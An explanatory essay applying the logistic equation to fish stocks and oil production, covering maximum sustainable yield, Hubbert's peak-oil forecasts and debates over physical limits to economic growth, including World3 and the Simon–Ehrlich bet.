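Fisheries scientists use the logistic equation to model the weight of fish in the sea, where young fish can replace the ones that people catch. Oil forecasters apply the same equation to the total amount of oil extracted so far, which comes from a supply that is not replenished.

A stock is an amount that exists at one time, such as the cod in a bay or the oil in a field. A flow is an amount produced or used per year, such as the cod catch. A fish stock produces new fish as long as enough adults remain, so fishing can in principle go on forever. Oil has almost no inflow. Hubbert (1956) pointed out in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* that the world's fossil fuels took 500 million years to accumulate, and that the amount that forms in the next few thousand years will be negligible.

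### The largest catch that can last

Let B be the weight of fish in the sea, K the weight the stock would reach if nobody fished, and C the yearly catch. The stock then changes by its logistic growth minus the catch:

dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − C

If the catch equals the growth, the stock stays the same size. Logistic growth is fastest when the stock is at half of K, where it equals rK/4. A catch of rK/4 is therefore the largest a fleet can take every year without shrinking the stock, which fisheries scientists call the maximum sustainable yield. The table gives the figures for a stock with a K of 400,000 tonnes and an r of 0.4 per year.

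| Stock (tonnes) | Catch that keeps it at this size (tonnes a year) | Share of the stock caught each year |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 300,000 | 30,000 | 10% |
| 240,000 | 38,400 | 16% |
| 200,000 | 40,000 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 30% |

A new fishery can catch more than this for some years. Fishing the stock down from 400,000 tonnes to 200,000 yields an extra 200,000 tonnes, but only once. Pauly and Froese (2020) warn in *MSY needs no epitaph—but it was abused* that analysts who treat such early catches as sustainable will overestimate what the stock can produce.

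Suppose the government sets a fixed quota of 45,000 tonnes a year. The stock can never grow by more than 40,000 tonnes a year, so it shrinks every year, whatever its size.

| Year | Stock (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 400,000 |
| 5 | 285,000 |
| 10 | 241,000 |
| 15 | 212,000 |
| 20 | 187,000 |
| 25 | 158,000 |
| 30 | 113,000 |
| 34 | 32,000 |
| 35 | 0 |

The most dangerous period is around year 17, when the stock is falling most slowly but its losses are about to accelerate. It is losing only 5,000 tonnes a year, about 2.5 per cent, which a survey of fish at sea could easily miss, and a manager might conclude that the stock was settling at a new level. Below 200,000 tonnes, growth falls as the stock shrinks while the quota stays the same, so the losses increase each year.

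Even a quota of exactly 40,000 tonnes is unsafe. If a bad winter reduces the stock from 200,000 tonnes to 190,000, growth drops to 39,900 tonnes. The shortfall is only 100 tonnes in the first year, but it increases every year, and after 95 years no fish are left.

Taking a fixed share of the stock is much safer. A fleet that catches 22.5 per cent of the fish each year takes 45,000 tonnes when the stock is 200,000 tonnes, the same as the fatal quota. But the catch falls as the stock shrinks, and the stock settles at 175,000 tonnes, with a catch of about 39,400 tonnes a year. This method works, but somebody has to estimate the stock every year.

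### Newfoundland's cod

Canada tried to manage the cod off Newfoundland and Labrador in roughly this way. In 1968, fleets mainly from Europe caught about 800,000 tonnes of this stock, far more than anyone had taken before, and catches then fell steeply. In 1977, Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 miles and excluded most of the foreign ships. Its policy was to take about a fifth of the fish each year.

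But government scientists overestimated the stock for much of the 1980s, so the quota, meant to be a fifth of the fish, was a far larger share. They relied partly on trawlers' catch rates, which stayed high because the remaining cod gathered in dense groups and crews became better at finding them. In 1989 the scientists revised their estimates and advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The government allowed 235,000, since a deeper cut would have closed fish plants. In July 1992 it closed the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. The weight of spawning cod had fallen to around 1 per cent of its level in the early 1960s.

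Canada's ban on commercial cod fishing was supposed to last two years, but the fishery did not reopen until 2024, with a quota of 18,000 tonnes, and the stock was still well below its size in the 1960s. A logistic stock would have grown from 1 per cent of K to half of K in 11 or 12 years with an r of 0.4, or in 23 years with an r of 0.2. Researchers have blamed the slow recovery on cold water, a shortage of the small fish that cod eat, seals and continued catches. Whatever the causes, the cod did not follow the logistic equation, in which a population grows fastest per head when it is smallest.

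### From a target to a limit

Maximum sustainable yield was used in international politics before it had a theoretical basis. Pauly and Froese trace the first version to Wilbert Chapman, an American official who in 1949 drew a bell-shaped curve of catch against fishing effort. The curve ran from too little fishing on the left, supposedly the case for the Latin American tuna that American boats wanted to catch, to too much on the right, as with the Alaskan salmon that Japan wanted. Chapman gave no reason for the shape, but in 1954 the biologist Milner Schaefer supplied one by deriving a curve of sustainable catches from the logistic equation.

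In 1977, fifteen years before Canada closed the cod fishery, the Canadian biologist Peter Larkin published an "epitaph" for the concept of maximum sustained yield. He objected that aiming for the exact maximum was too risky when nobody knew the numbers precisely. The calculation also ignored the costs of fishing and the fish's predators and prey, and it treated separate populations as one. Suppose the 400,000 tonnes in the example are really two stocks of 200,000 that swim together, one with an r of 0.6 and the other with an r of 0.2. A fleet that takes a fifth of each every year, which would be the right share if both stocks had the average r, leaves 133,000 tonnes of the first and gradually wipes out the second.

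Something similar happened to orange roughy, a deep-sea fish that gathers to spawn around underwater mountains. Pauly and Froese report that managers added up the populations of different mountains and calculated one maximum yield for them all, and many of the gatherings collapsed. Pauly and Froese still consider Larkin's epitaph premature. They blame misuse, including the use of more flexible versions of Schaefer's model that let agencies aim for stocks of only 30 to 40 per cent of K.

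Their defence of the original model is only partly convincing. They say that the alternatives, including one in which growth peaks at 37 per cent of K, as in the Gompertz curve, lack a basis in biology. But real populations often have lopsided growth curves, so there is no special reason to assume that growth peaks at half of K either. Their case for caution is stronger. In the example, keeping the stock at 60 per cent of K instead of 50 reduces the catch by only 4 per cent and the share of the stock that the fleet must take by a fifth. If the stock actually followed a Gompertz curve, keeping it at 60 per cent would still yield about 83 per cent of the maximum catch.

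Official advice has moved toward keeping fish stocks above the size that gives the maximum sustainable yield. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea made that yield a goal in 1982, but a 1995 UN agreement treated the corresponding rate of fishing as a limit to stay below. A manager who aims exactly at the stock size that gives the maximum will be below it about half the time. European rules from 2013 aim for stocks above that size. Australia aims for the most profitable catch, which also requires a larger stock because plentiful fish cost less to catch.

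### Hubbert's bell

M. King Hubbert was a geologist at Shell. His method applies the logistic equation to Q, the oil that people have extracted since production began. If U is the total they will ever extract and a is the growth rate when Q is tiny, then yearly output is

dQ/dt = aQ(1 − Q/U)

Cumulative production, Q, follows an S-curve that levels off at U, the total recoverable oil. Yearly output is the slope of that curve, so it forms a symmetrical bell, rising by a nearly constant percentage each year at first and eventually falling by the same percentage. It peaks at aU/4, when half the recoverable oil has been produced. The algebra is the same as for fish, but while managers can hold a fish stock at K/2 and harvest rK/4 every year, they can't hold Q at U/2 and keep producing oil, because every barrel produced raises Q.

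Dividing both sides by Q gives the plot that forecasters use to estimate the total:

output / Q = a − (a/U) × Q

The straight line reaches zero at the ceiling, here U, as in Bradshaw and colleagues' plot of population growth. Suppose a region has extracted 40 billion barrels and produces 1.92 billion a year, or 4.8 per cent of that amount. When it has extracted 80 billion, it produces 2.88 billion a year, or 3.6 per cent. The share has fallen by 1.2 points over 40 billion barrels, so at that rate it will reach zero after another 120 billion. U is therefore 200 billion barrels, and output will peak at 3 billion a year when the region has extracted 100 billion.

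Brandt (2009), in *Methods of forecasting future oil supply*, notes that Hubbert never justified in detail his choice of the logistic curve for oil. One later explanation is that geologists learn from each discovery where to look next, which speeds up discovery, but each discovery also leaves less oil to find, which slows it down. If the rate of discovery is proportional to both the amount already found and the amount remaining, cumulative discoveries follow a logistic curve. Production may not follow the same pattern, because wars, taxes and prices also affect when companies pump. Another explanation is that the combined output of thousands of independent fields forms a bell curve, as the sums of many dice do. Brandt rejects it because oil producers respond to the same prices and crises, so their fields are not independent.

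The method also requires the forecaster to decide in advance which quantity has a ceiling. On his blog Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy fitted two logistic curves to the history of American energy use. In one, yearly use levels off at 4.4 terawatts, as it might with renewable sources. In the other, the ceiling applies to all the energy ever used, so yearly use peaks in 2009 at just over 3.1 terawatts and then declines towards zero. Both fitted the data well, so a forecaster could not tell from the data whether the country was approaching a plateau or a long decline.

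### Hubbert's forecasts and the American revival

Hubbert drew his 1956 forecasts by hand on graph paper, without using the logistic formula. Output had to begin and end at zero, and the area under the curve had to equal the total amount of oil. For the United States, each rectangle of the grid stood for 25 billion barrels, so an estimated total of 150 billion filled six rectangles, of which Americans had already used about two. Because output was still rising and worn-out fields decline slowly, he saw almost no way to draw the curve without putting the peak at about 1965. Adding 50 billion barrels delayed the peak only until about 1970. For the world, with a total of 1,250 billion barrels, he put the peak at about 2000.

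American output did peak in 1970, and Hubbert became famous. But Brandt points out that in 1953 Eugene Ayres had given 1970 as one of two possible dates for the peak, and that analysts at Chase Manhattan Bank published a forecast of 1970 a month before Hubbert did. Hubbert's curve was also too low. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* compares his forecast of 3 billion barrels for 1970 with actual output of 3.5 billion.

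Output then declined, with interruptions, to 1.8 billion barrels in 2008. *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023) describes how companies then learned to drill sideways through shale and crack the rock with high-pressure water, which released oil that had been out of reach. Production passed the 1970 record in 2018 and reached 4.5 billion barrels in 2019, more than six times the figure for that year on even the higher of Hubbert's curves. In 2025 the country produced about 13.6 million barrels a day, or nearly 5 billion for the year.

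The straight-line plot would not have predicted the revival either. By the start of 1956, the United States had extracted 52.5 billion barrels, and the latest year's output was 4.6 per cent of that total. By the end of 2008 it had extracted about 198 billion, and yearly output had fallen to 0.9 per cent of the total. A line through those two points reaches zero at about 234 billion barrels. But by the end of 2021 the country had extracted 239 billion, and yearly output had recovered to 1.7 per cent of the total. If production followed a single logistic curve, that share would only fall, so oil production had failed the test that Yule proposed for populations.

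Hubbert's 1956 paper includes an example of such a revival. Oil output in Illinois peaked soon after 1905, declined for 25 years and then rose to a much higher peak in 1940, because geologists had begun to use the seismograph to find buried oil. Hubbert wrote that output could pass through "one or several maxima", but he drew a single peak for the whole country. He expected better extraction techniques to slow the decline rather than reverse it.

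Hubbert's forecast predicted the peak 14 years ahead and described the next four decades roughly correctly. It covered the oil that companies could produce with the techniques of the time, and it failed when those techniques changed. Deming goes too far in concluding that the method never had any predictive value. Deming also attributes the error partly to Hubbert's politics, but Hubbert's support in the 1930s for government by engineers has no bearing on whether the curve was right.

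### How often do regions follow the bell?

The United States is one case, chosen because it is famous. In 2007 Brandt tested the idea on 139 production records, ranging from American states to groups of countries. He fitted three shapes to each record: a bell, two straight lines that meet in a peak, and an exponential rise followed by an exponential fall. He also fitted a lopsided version of each shape, and compared the fits using a statistical measure that penalises extra parameters.

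Only 16 of the 139 records clearly matched none of the shapes, so production in most regions had risen and fallen in a fairly simple way, or was still rising. When Brandt allowed only symmetrical shapes, the bell fitted best in 59 regions and the other two in 26 each. The bell is therefore the best single description, though it fitted best in fewer than half the regions. Brandt's bell was a Gaussian curve, which resembles Hubbert's but has thinner tails.

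In 67 of the 74 regions that were past their peak, output fell more slowly than it had risen. Weighted by production, the average rise was about 6 per cent a year and the average fall about 2 per cent. Hubbert's symmetrical curve would therefore overstate the rate of decline in most of these regions. The classification was also provisional, since in 2007 the United States still seemed to be past its peak.

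### Fifty years of world peaks

Forecasts of world oil production have done worse. Sandberg and colleagues took a list of published predictions from Wikipedia and plotted the predicted peak years against the years the predictions were published. New predictions of an imminent peak kept appearing while output kept rising. The table gives some well-known examples.

| Made in | Forecaster | World peak expected |
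|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Hubbert | About 2000 |
| 1977 | President Carter | 1983 to 1985 |
| 1998 | Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère | Shortly after 2000 |
| 2000 | Albert Bartlett | 2004, if the total was 2 trillion barrels |

By Deming's figures, world oil output rose from 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 to 34 billion in 2018. Not every forecaster on the list fitted a curve, and some of the predicted dates were still in the future when Sandberg and colleagues wrote. But the failed forecasts all erred in the same direction, which is hard to explain as bad luck. The forecasters had long production records and were right that the amount of oil underground is finite.

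The estimate of total recoverable oil was the weak point. Bartlett (2000), in *An Analysis of U.S. and World Oil Production Patterns Using Hubbert-Style Curves*, calculated that every extra billion barrels would delay the peak by about five and a half days, so an extra trillion would delay it by about 15 years. Past output is little help in choosing the total. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert's model*, a curve with a total of 600 billion barrels fits the record almost as well as one with 150 billion.

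### Why the total keeps changing

The amount of oil in the ground is fixed for practical purposes, but U, the amount that people will eventually extract, can change with technology and prices. Hubbert noted in 1956 that companies were recovering only about a third of the oil they found. Suppose a field contains 900 million barrels, of which 300 million can be recovered. If injecting steam raises the share to 40 per cent, the recoverable total becomes 360 million without any new discoveries. If another 100 million barrels would cost $70 each to produce, they count towards the total when oil sells for $90 but not when it sells for $50.

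Reserves, the figure newspapers usually quote, are smaller still. They include only the oil that companies have found and can produce profitably with present techniques. Brandt compares them to an inventory. Dividing reserves by yearly use does not show when oil will end, just as having two weeks' worth of bread on the shelves does not mean a shop will soon run out of bread forever. In 1909 the American geologist David Day made a calculation of this kind and estimated that the country's oil would last 90 years at the rate of use at the time, or 25 if use kept growing.

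The economists Morris Adelman and Michael Lynch argued in 1997 that the real mistake was treating the recoverable total as fixed. Others replied that estimates of the world total had begun to level off. The American record supports Adelman and Lynch, but not every optimist. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists official estimates from the 1960s alongside Hubbert's 150 to 200 billion barrels. One letter from the geologist Vincent McKelvey, later head of the US Geological Survey, implied between 885 billion and 1,000 billion. Deming says that critics such as McKelvey were right about abundance. Hubbert's total was too low, but the country has so far extracted less than a third of what McKelvey's letter implied.

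### A peak set by demand

Output can also follow a bell curve because people stop wanting the fuel. Deming cites Pennsylvania's anthracite coal, whose production rose and fell nearly symmetrically. Plenty of anthracite is still in the ground, but customers switched to other fuels. A curve fitted to the output would have looked like a success for Hubbert's method, even though depletion didn't cause the decline. The cause matters to anyone who buys or sells oil, because prices tend to rise when supply runs short, but when demand falls they tend to drop and some of the oil stays underground.

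The argument about peak oil is now mostly about demand. The International Energy Agency, which advises mainly rich oil-importing countries, publishes several scenarios each year instead of one forecast. Fortune (2025) reported that in the 2025 scenarios, oil demand peaks around 2030 if governments carry out the policies they have announced. If they keep only the policies already in force, demand rises from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 113 million in 2050. According to AGSI, the agency dropped this second scenario after 2019 and restored it under pressure from Washington.

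The 2026 edition appeared in November, after the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz had cut off much of the Gulf's oil. Beer (2026), in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, reports the agency's conclusion that the crisis has permanently changed how the world uses energy. But fossil fuel demand falls only slightly in four of the agency's five scenarios. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, quotes the agency as describing the outlook as one of "profound uncertainty".

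OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, expects no peak in oil demand before 2050. Novruz (2026), in *OPEC*, gives the organisation's forecasts as 113.3 million barrels a day in 2030, 121.7 million in 2040 and 124.1 million in 2050. OPEC put 2025 demand at 105.1 million, including biofuels, which the agency's figure of 100 million excludes. Demand in this forecast still rises, but more and more slowly, so a chart of it would resemble the top of an S-curve. The annual increase is 1.6 million barrels a day until 2030, 0.8 million in the 2030s and 0.2 million in the 2040s.

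OPEC's members depend largely on oil revenue, so they have an interest in predicting strong demand. MarineLink's *OPEC Maintains Robust Oil Growth Forecast Over Next Four Years* (2026) notes that OPEC's forecasts are higher than those of others in the industry. Enerdata's *OPEC sees global oil demand growth at 0.2 mb/d in 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OPEC expected demand to average 105.7 million barrels a day for the year. To reach 113.3 million by 2030, demand would then have to grow by 1.9 million barrels a day every year, more than nine times the growth expected for 2026.

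## Whether consumption must stop growing on a finite planet

On a planet of fixed size, the use of fuel, metal or land cannot grow by a constant percentage forever. Many people draw the stronger conclusion that growth will end soon, or in a crash. Their argument has four steps:

1. The use of some physical quantity, such as energy or copper, grows by a constant percentage a year.
2. The supply of it is bounded, or the Earth can absorb only a limited amount of its waste.
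3. The growth must therefore end by a date that anyone can calculate.
4. The end is near, or will come as a crash.

If consumption grows by a constant percentage and supply is bounded, growth must stop by some date, because anything that grows this way eventually passes any fixed number. It could stop earlier for other reasons. But this doesn't show that the end is near or that a crash will follow. Showing that the end is near requires measuring the limit and comparing it with present use. Predicting a crash also requires knowing how people will respond as the limit approaches. A logistic population levels off smoothly at its limit, whereas the reindeer of St Matthew Island far overshot theirs.

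### Energy use and sunlight

Let U be present use, L the limit and g the yearly growth rate. Use reaches the limit after T years, when U × (1 + g)^T = L. Solving for T gives

T = ln(L/U) / ln(1 + g)

People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* gives the sunlight absorbed by the Earth as about 120,000 terawatts, which is 6,000 times as much. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), Murphy assumes that energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, close to the average of the past century. At that rate, it multiplies by ten every hundred years and would match the absorbed sunlight in about 380 years.

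| Yearly growth | Years until use reaches 120,000 terawatts | Years if the limit were ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,740 | 2,210 |
| 1% | 870 | 1,110 |
| 2.3% | 380 | 480 |
| 3% | 290 | 370 |

The date when growth must stop depends much more on the growth rate than on the size of the limit. At 2.3 per cent a year, a limit ten times higher would delay it by only a century. Murphy calculates that at this rate people would need the Sun's entire output after 1,300 years, and that of every star in the Milky Way 1,100 years later. They could not reach most of those stars in time, because even light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

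Nuclear power could supply more energy than sunlight does, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Radiation increases with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so doubling the heat the Earth must radiate would raise its absolute temperature by 19 per cent. In Murphy's simplified model, the average surface temperature is about 15°C today and would be about 63°C when waste heat equalled absorbed sunlight. It would reach the boiling point of water after another 33 years of growth. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, used results from detailed climate models and found that the planet would become uninhabitable even sooner, after about 300 years. They add that moving power stations or factories into space would avoid the problem.

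This shows that energy use on Earth cannot keep growing at 2.3 per cent a year for another four centuries. Murphy says the calculation illustrates how absurd it is to extrapolate past growth blindly and is not a prediction. Energy growth has already slowed. Murphy's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) put average growth in the United States since 1650 at 2.9 per cent a year, but world energy demand grew by only about 1.3 per cent a year in the decade to 2023, and then by 2.2 per cent in 2024. At 1.3 per cent a year, it would take about 670 years for energy use to match the sunlight Earth absorbs.

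Waste heat is still a small problem, so the calculation is no evidence that a limit is close. Spread over the Earth's surface, 20 terawatts comes to 0.04 watts per square metre, while the build-up of greenhouse gases traps about 1 watt. Some other limit, such as the amount of carbon dioxide people are willing to put into the air, may matter much sooner, but showing this requires measuring that limit separately.

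### How long a fixed stock lasts

A stock of ore, unlike the flow of sunlight, runs out even without growth. Suppose it would last s years at the present rate of use, u, so that it contains s × u tonnes. If use grows continuously at a rate r, people extract u(e^(rT) − 1)/r tonnes in T years. Setting this equal to s × u and solving for T gives the life of the stock:

T = ln(1 + rs) / r

A stock that would last 400 years at the present rate of use would last about 85.5 years if use grew by 3 per cent a year, because ln(1 + 0.03 × 400) / 0.03 ≈ 85.5.

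| Supply at present use | Life at 1% growth | Life at 2% growth | Life at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 69 years | 55 years | 46 years |
| 400 years | 161 years | 110 years | 86 years |
| 4,000 years | 371 years | 220 years | 160 years |

Finding ten times as much ore therefore doesn't double the life of a 400-year stock if use grows by 3 per cent a year. But the formula is just as sensitive to a decline. If use falls by a quarter of a per cent a year, the 400-year stock never quite runs out, because all future use adds up to exactly 400 times current annual use.

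*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, includes a table of such calculations. In 1970 known copper reserves equalled 36 years of use at the current rate. With use growing by 4.6 per cent a year, they would have lasted 21 years, and five times as much copper would have lasted 48. Since 1970, mines have produced more than twice that year's reserves, yet reserves are now about three times as large and equal about 43 years of mining at the present rate.

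This happened because exploration and better techniques add to copper reserves, as they do to oil reserves. The right figure for the formula is the total that people will ever be able to extract, which nobody knows.

Critics later claimed that Meadows and her colleagues had predicted that resources would run out by 1990 or 2000. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, shows that these critics took the shorter lifetimes from the table and ignored the column that assumed reserves five times as large. He also argues that the usable total must be smaller than the amount of metal in the Earth's crust, because most of that metal is so dilute that extracting it would take too much energy and water. Miners generally use the best ores first. Murphy's *Ruthless Extrapolation* gives the example of the Kennecott mines in Alaska, where some ore was 70 per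 cent copper, while most copper ore mined today contains less than 1 per cent.

### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

If poorer ores make metals harder to obtain, prices should rise. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that they would not. Paul Ehrlich and his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren accepted. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and imagined buying $200 worth of each. If this $1,000 basket cost more in September 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less, they would pay him. The world's population grew by nearly 900 million during the decade, but the prices of all five metals fell after inflation. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

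Simon's win depended on the dates. Metal prices were high in 1980 after the commodity boom of the 1970s, and a scheme that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. Economists later reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008, and Ehrlich's side won about six times in ten. It would have won easily from 2000 to 2010, when China was buying huge quantities of metal.

Neither result settles much, because a price reflects current demand and the cost of mining the next tonne, and it can fall for decades while the best deposits run out. Over longer periods, though, the record is closer to Simon's view than to Ehrlich's. Abbot and Malani describe the prices of raw materials as largely constant for decades, if not centuries, even as people have used far more of them. Better mining techniques have apparently made up for poorer ores so far.

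### World3 and why delay leads to overshoot

*The Limits to Growth* was mainly about the danger of a crash. The Club of Rome, an international group concerned with long-term global problems, commissioned the study. Meadows and her colleagues used a computer model called World3, which simulates the world from 1900 to 2100 in five connected parts: population, industrial capital, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution.

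Two feedback loops drive growth in World3. More people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later, and more factories make it possible to build still more factories. Other loops slow growth. Farmland is limited, pollution harms health and crops, and non-renewable resources become more expensive to extract as they run down.

Turner explains that in the model, mining and drilling take 5 per cent of industrial capital until about half of the original resources are gone. The share then climbs steeply, reaching 60 per cent when a quarter remains. If resource use has long been growing by 4 per cent a year, the remaining stock falls from a half to a quarter in about ten years. Industry then has too little capital to replace worn-out factories or supply farms with machinery and fertiliser. Food production falls and the death rate rises.

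Delays make such a crash more likely. In the model, persistent pollution takes 20 years to have its full effect. If emissions grow by 3.5 per cent a year, they double in that time, so by the time people feel the full effect of one year's emissions, they are already emitting twice as much. Cutting emissions then doesn't help at once, because the effects of the last 20 years' emissions are still to come.

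Meadows and her colleagues published 12 scenarios in 1972. The table describes the 2004 edition's versions of four of these scenarios, which researchers have compared with data.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical patterns continue | Collapse, because resources become too expensive |
| Doubled resources | Twice the non-renewable resources | Collapse, because of pollution |
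| Comprehensive technology | Doubled resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Decline without collapse, because technology becomes costly |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, small families and a deliberate limit on industrial output | Population and welfare level off |

Economists objected that World3 has no prices. When a resource becomes scarce, its price should rise, which gives people a reason to use less and companies a reason to find a substitute. Herrington replies in *Update to limits to growth* (2021) that prices often fail to include environmental damage, and that many governments still subsidise fossil fuels. This reply is good for pollution but weaker for metals, because mining companies bear the higher cost of mining poorer ores whether or not anyone taxes the damage.

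*Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025) repeats another objection, that World3 is sensitive to its parameters and starting values. According to *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026), defenders answer that most runs collapse anyway. Turner reran the model with the critics' changes and found that the details differed but the overshoot and collapse remained. These results describe World3 and don't necessarily apply to the real world, because all the runs share the same basic structure. For example, industrial output in the model doesn't level off when people have enough goods, but keeps growing until a shortage, pollution or a deliberate policy stops it.

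### Testing the scenarios

Turner compared the original scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that business as usual fitted best. In 2000, its food supply per person was within about 5 per cent of the real figure, and its industrial output per person was within 15 per cent. Its population also matched closely, but only because the model's birth and death rates were both too high and the errors cancelled out. The stabilised world scenario had about 25 per cent fewer people than the real world.

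But the business-as-usual scenario doesn't collapse until well into the twenty-first century, so Turner was testing only its years of growth. The other two scenarios he examined assumed big changes in technology or policy. Their poor fit shows that the world had not made those changes, not that it would collapse without them.

Herrington used the 2004 version of the model and added the scenario with doubled resources. She checked ten variables, including population, food, pollution and industrial output, and counted how often each scenario fitted best, giving tied scenarios a point each. Comprehensive technology scored seven, doubled resources six, business as usual four and the stabilised world three. Growth stops within about a decade in both leading scenarios, but only the one with doubled resources leads to a collapse.

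The counts exaggerate the differences between the scenarios. Three of the scenarios had populations within 5 or 6 per cent of the real figure, and the stabilised world was off by 11 per cent. Herrington notes that the scenarios often do not diverge significantly until 2020, when her data ended. She had to distinguish many of them by their recent rates of change, and she warns that another year of data could alter the result. On human welfare, comprehensive technology ranked first only because its rate of change was off by 40 per cent, within the 50 per cent she allowed, while doubled resources was off by 62 per cent.

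Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a computer program to adjust 35 parameters in World3 to fit about 50 years of data. This reduced the total error by 18 per cent compared with the business-as-usual run. The new run still collapses, between 2024 and 2030, because of resource depletion. But some of the adjusted values are hard to believe. The average life of industrial capital rose from 2 years to 15, and the delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to more than 110. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75 to 102 per cent, which is impossible. Adjusting so many parameters may reduce the error without making the model more realistic.

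Nebel and colleagues also cited signs that the turning point had arrived. The Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, had begun to fall after 2019, and the world's death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964. Covid-19 is a better explanation, since the index has now passed its 2019 level and the death rate has fallen again. Berndt Warm continued the comparison in January 2026 in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, using motor vehicle production to represent industry. Vehicle production is a poor substitute for all of industry, since people can buy fewer cars while buying more of other things.

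None of these comparisons tests the collapse in the model. Nebel and colleagues say that the model's connections are valid only while the curves are rising, because people would reorganise their economies in a crisis, and that nobody should rely on its timing of the peak. Murphy is right that it is too early to call the model wrong, and for the same reason it is too early to say that the data have confirmed it.

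### Can income grow without more energy and materials?

Many economists reply that income measures the value of what people produce, not its weight. Abbot and Malani give the example of a country that has only land, which it uses for housing and entertainment. If builders learn to put up taller buildings, the same land holds more homes, and if someone invents television, one stage can entertain millions. Income rises in both cases, although the amount of land stays the same.

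For energy, they split the growth rate into three parts. Energy use grows at the rate of population growth, plus the growth of income per person, minus the growth of income per unit of energy. From 1965 to 2020 the yearly averages were

1.54% + 1.73% − 1.20% = 2.07%

Income therefore grew faster than energy use, which economists call relative decoupling, but energy use still roughly tripled. Absolute decoupling, in which income rises while energy use stays level or falls, would require income per unit of energy to grow at least as fast as total income.

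Materials show a similar pattern. The United Nations estimates that the world extracted about 31 billion tonnes of biomass, fossil fuels, metals and minerals in 1970, and about 107 billion in 2024. Extraction grew by 2.3 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent for the world economy. Extraction per person rose from 8.4 tonnes to 13.2.

Some countries have achieved absolute decoupling of energy use from economic growth. Britain used at least a quarter less energy in 2023 than in 2005, although its economy had grown by about a quarter. Part of the reason is that British consumers buy goods made abroad, and the energy used to make them counts in other countries' figures. Murphy cites research that found the same effect in Switzerland. World totals avoid this problem because they count energy wherever it is used, and world energy use is still rising.

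Better machines cannot raise income per unit of energy forever. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80 to 90 per cent efficient, and that the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. If their efficiency improved by 1.2 per cent a year, lamps would reach that limit in 92 years. After that, income per unit of energy could keep rising only if people spent a growing share of their income on things that need little energy.

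Murphy thinks growth without greater use of physical resources must also end. If half of the economy depended on physical resources when their use stopped growing, and the whole economy kept growing tenfold every century, the physical share would fall to 5 per cent after 100 years and 0.5 per cent after 200. Food and energy would cost almost nothing compared with incomes, and one rich person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. Murphy concludes that the price of necessities would stop falling relative to income, which would halt growth in the rest of the economy.

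A necessity's share of the economy can shrink. Farming once employed most people and now accounts for only a few per cent of the world economy, although everyone still has to eat. But the supply of food grew enormously during that change, and Murphy asks what happens when the supply of necessities is fixed. The answer depends on how easily people can replace one input with another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Let E be a fixed supply of energy and X all other inputs to production, including machines and skill. The table compares two formulas for output, Y. The elasticity is 1 in Y = √(XE) and one half in Y = 2/(1/X + 1/E).

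| X, with E fixed at 1 | Output if the elasticity is 1 | Output if the elasticity is one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.00 |

With an elasticity of 1, output grows without limit even though energy doesn't. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can at most double, and almost all income goes to energy as it becomes the bottleneck. Murphy's conclusion holds if the elasticity stays below 1. Abbot and Malani mostly use formulas in which it equals 1, which rules out such a ceiling by assumption.

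There is evidence that people can change which resources they use. Between about 1960 and 2019, world use of aluminium grew by 4.6 per cent a year, copper by 2.9 per cent, lead by 1.0 per cent and tin by 0.8 per cent. Land use hardly grew. This makes it less likely that a shortage of one metal would end growth. But replacing tin with aluminium is easier than replacing energy, because every physical process needs energy. Kümmel (2024) bases the case for limits on this point in *Entropy and the Limits to Growth*.

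In Abbot and Malani's main model, energy has a 2 per cent share of output, so halving the world's energy supply would reduce output by only 1.4 per cent. That share may be reasonable for small changes in supply, but hospitals, farms and factories could not run almost as before on half the energy. The small share also explains why their forecasts vary so much. They assume that output keeps growing at its historical rate, so extra energy use must make up for any slowdown in innovation. If productivity growth falls by 0.1 percentage points, energy use must grow 5 percentage points faster. Depending on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, the model reaches the waste heat limit in less than 100 years or never. Abbot and Malani conclude that limits certainly exist but that nobody can yet say when they will matter. Their results support that uncertainty about timing better than their hope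 for a thousand years of growth.

### When demand levels off

Growth in energy use could also stop because people no longer want more. Population growth accounted for about three quarters of the increase in energy use from 1965 to 2020, and most projections show the population peaking this century. If the population stopped growing and the other trends continued, energy use would grow by only 0.53 per cent a year. Abbot and Malani calculate that waste heat would then make the Earth uninhabitable in 1,500 to 2,000 years instead of 300.

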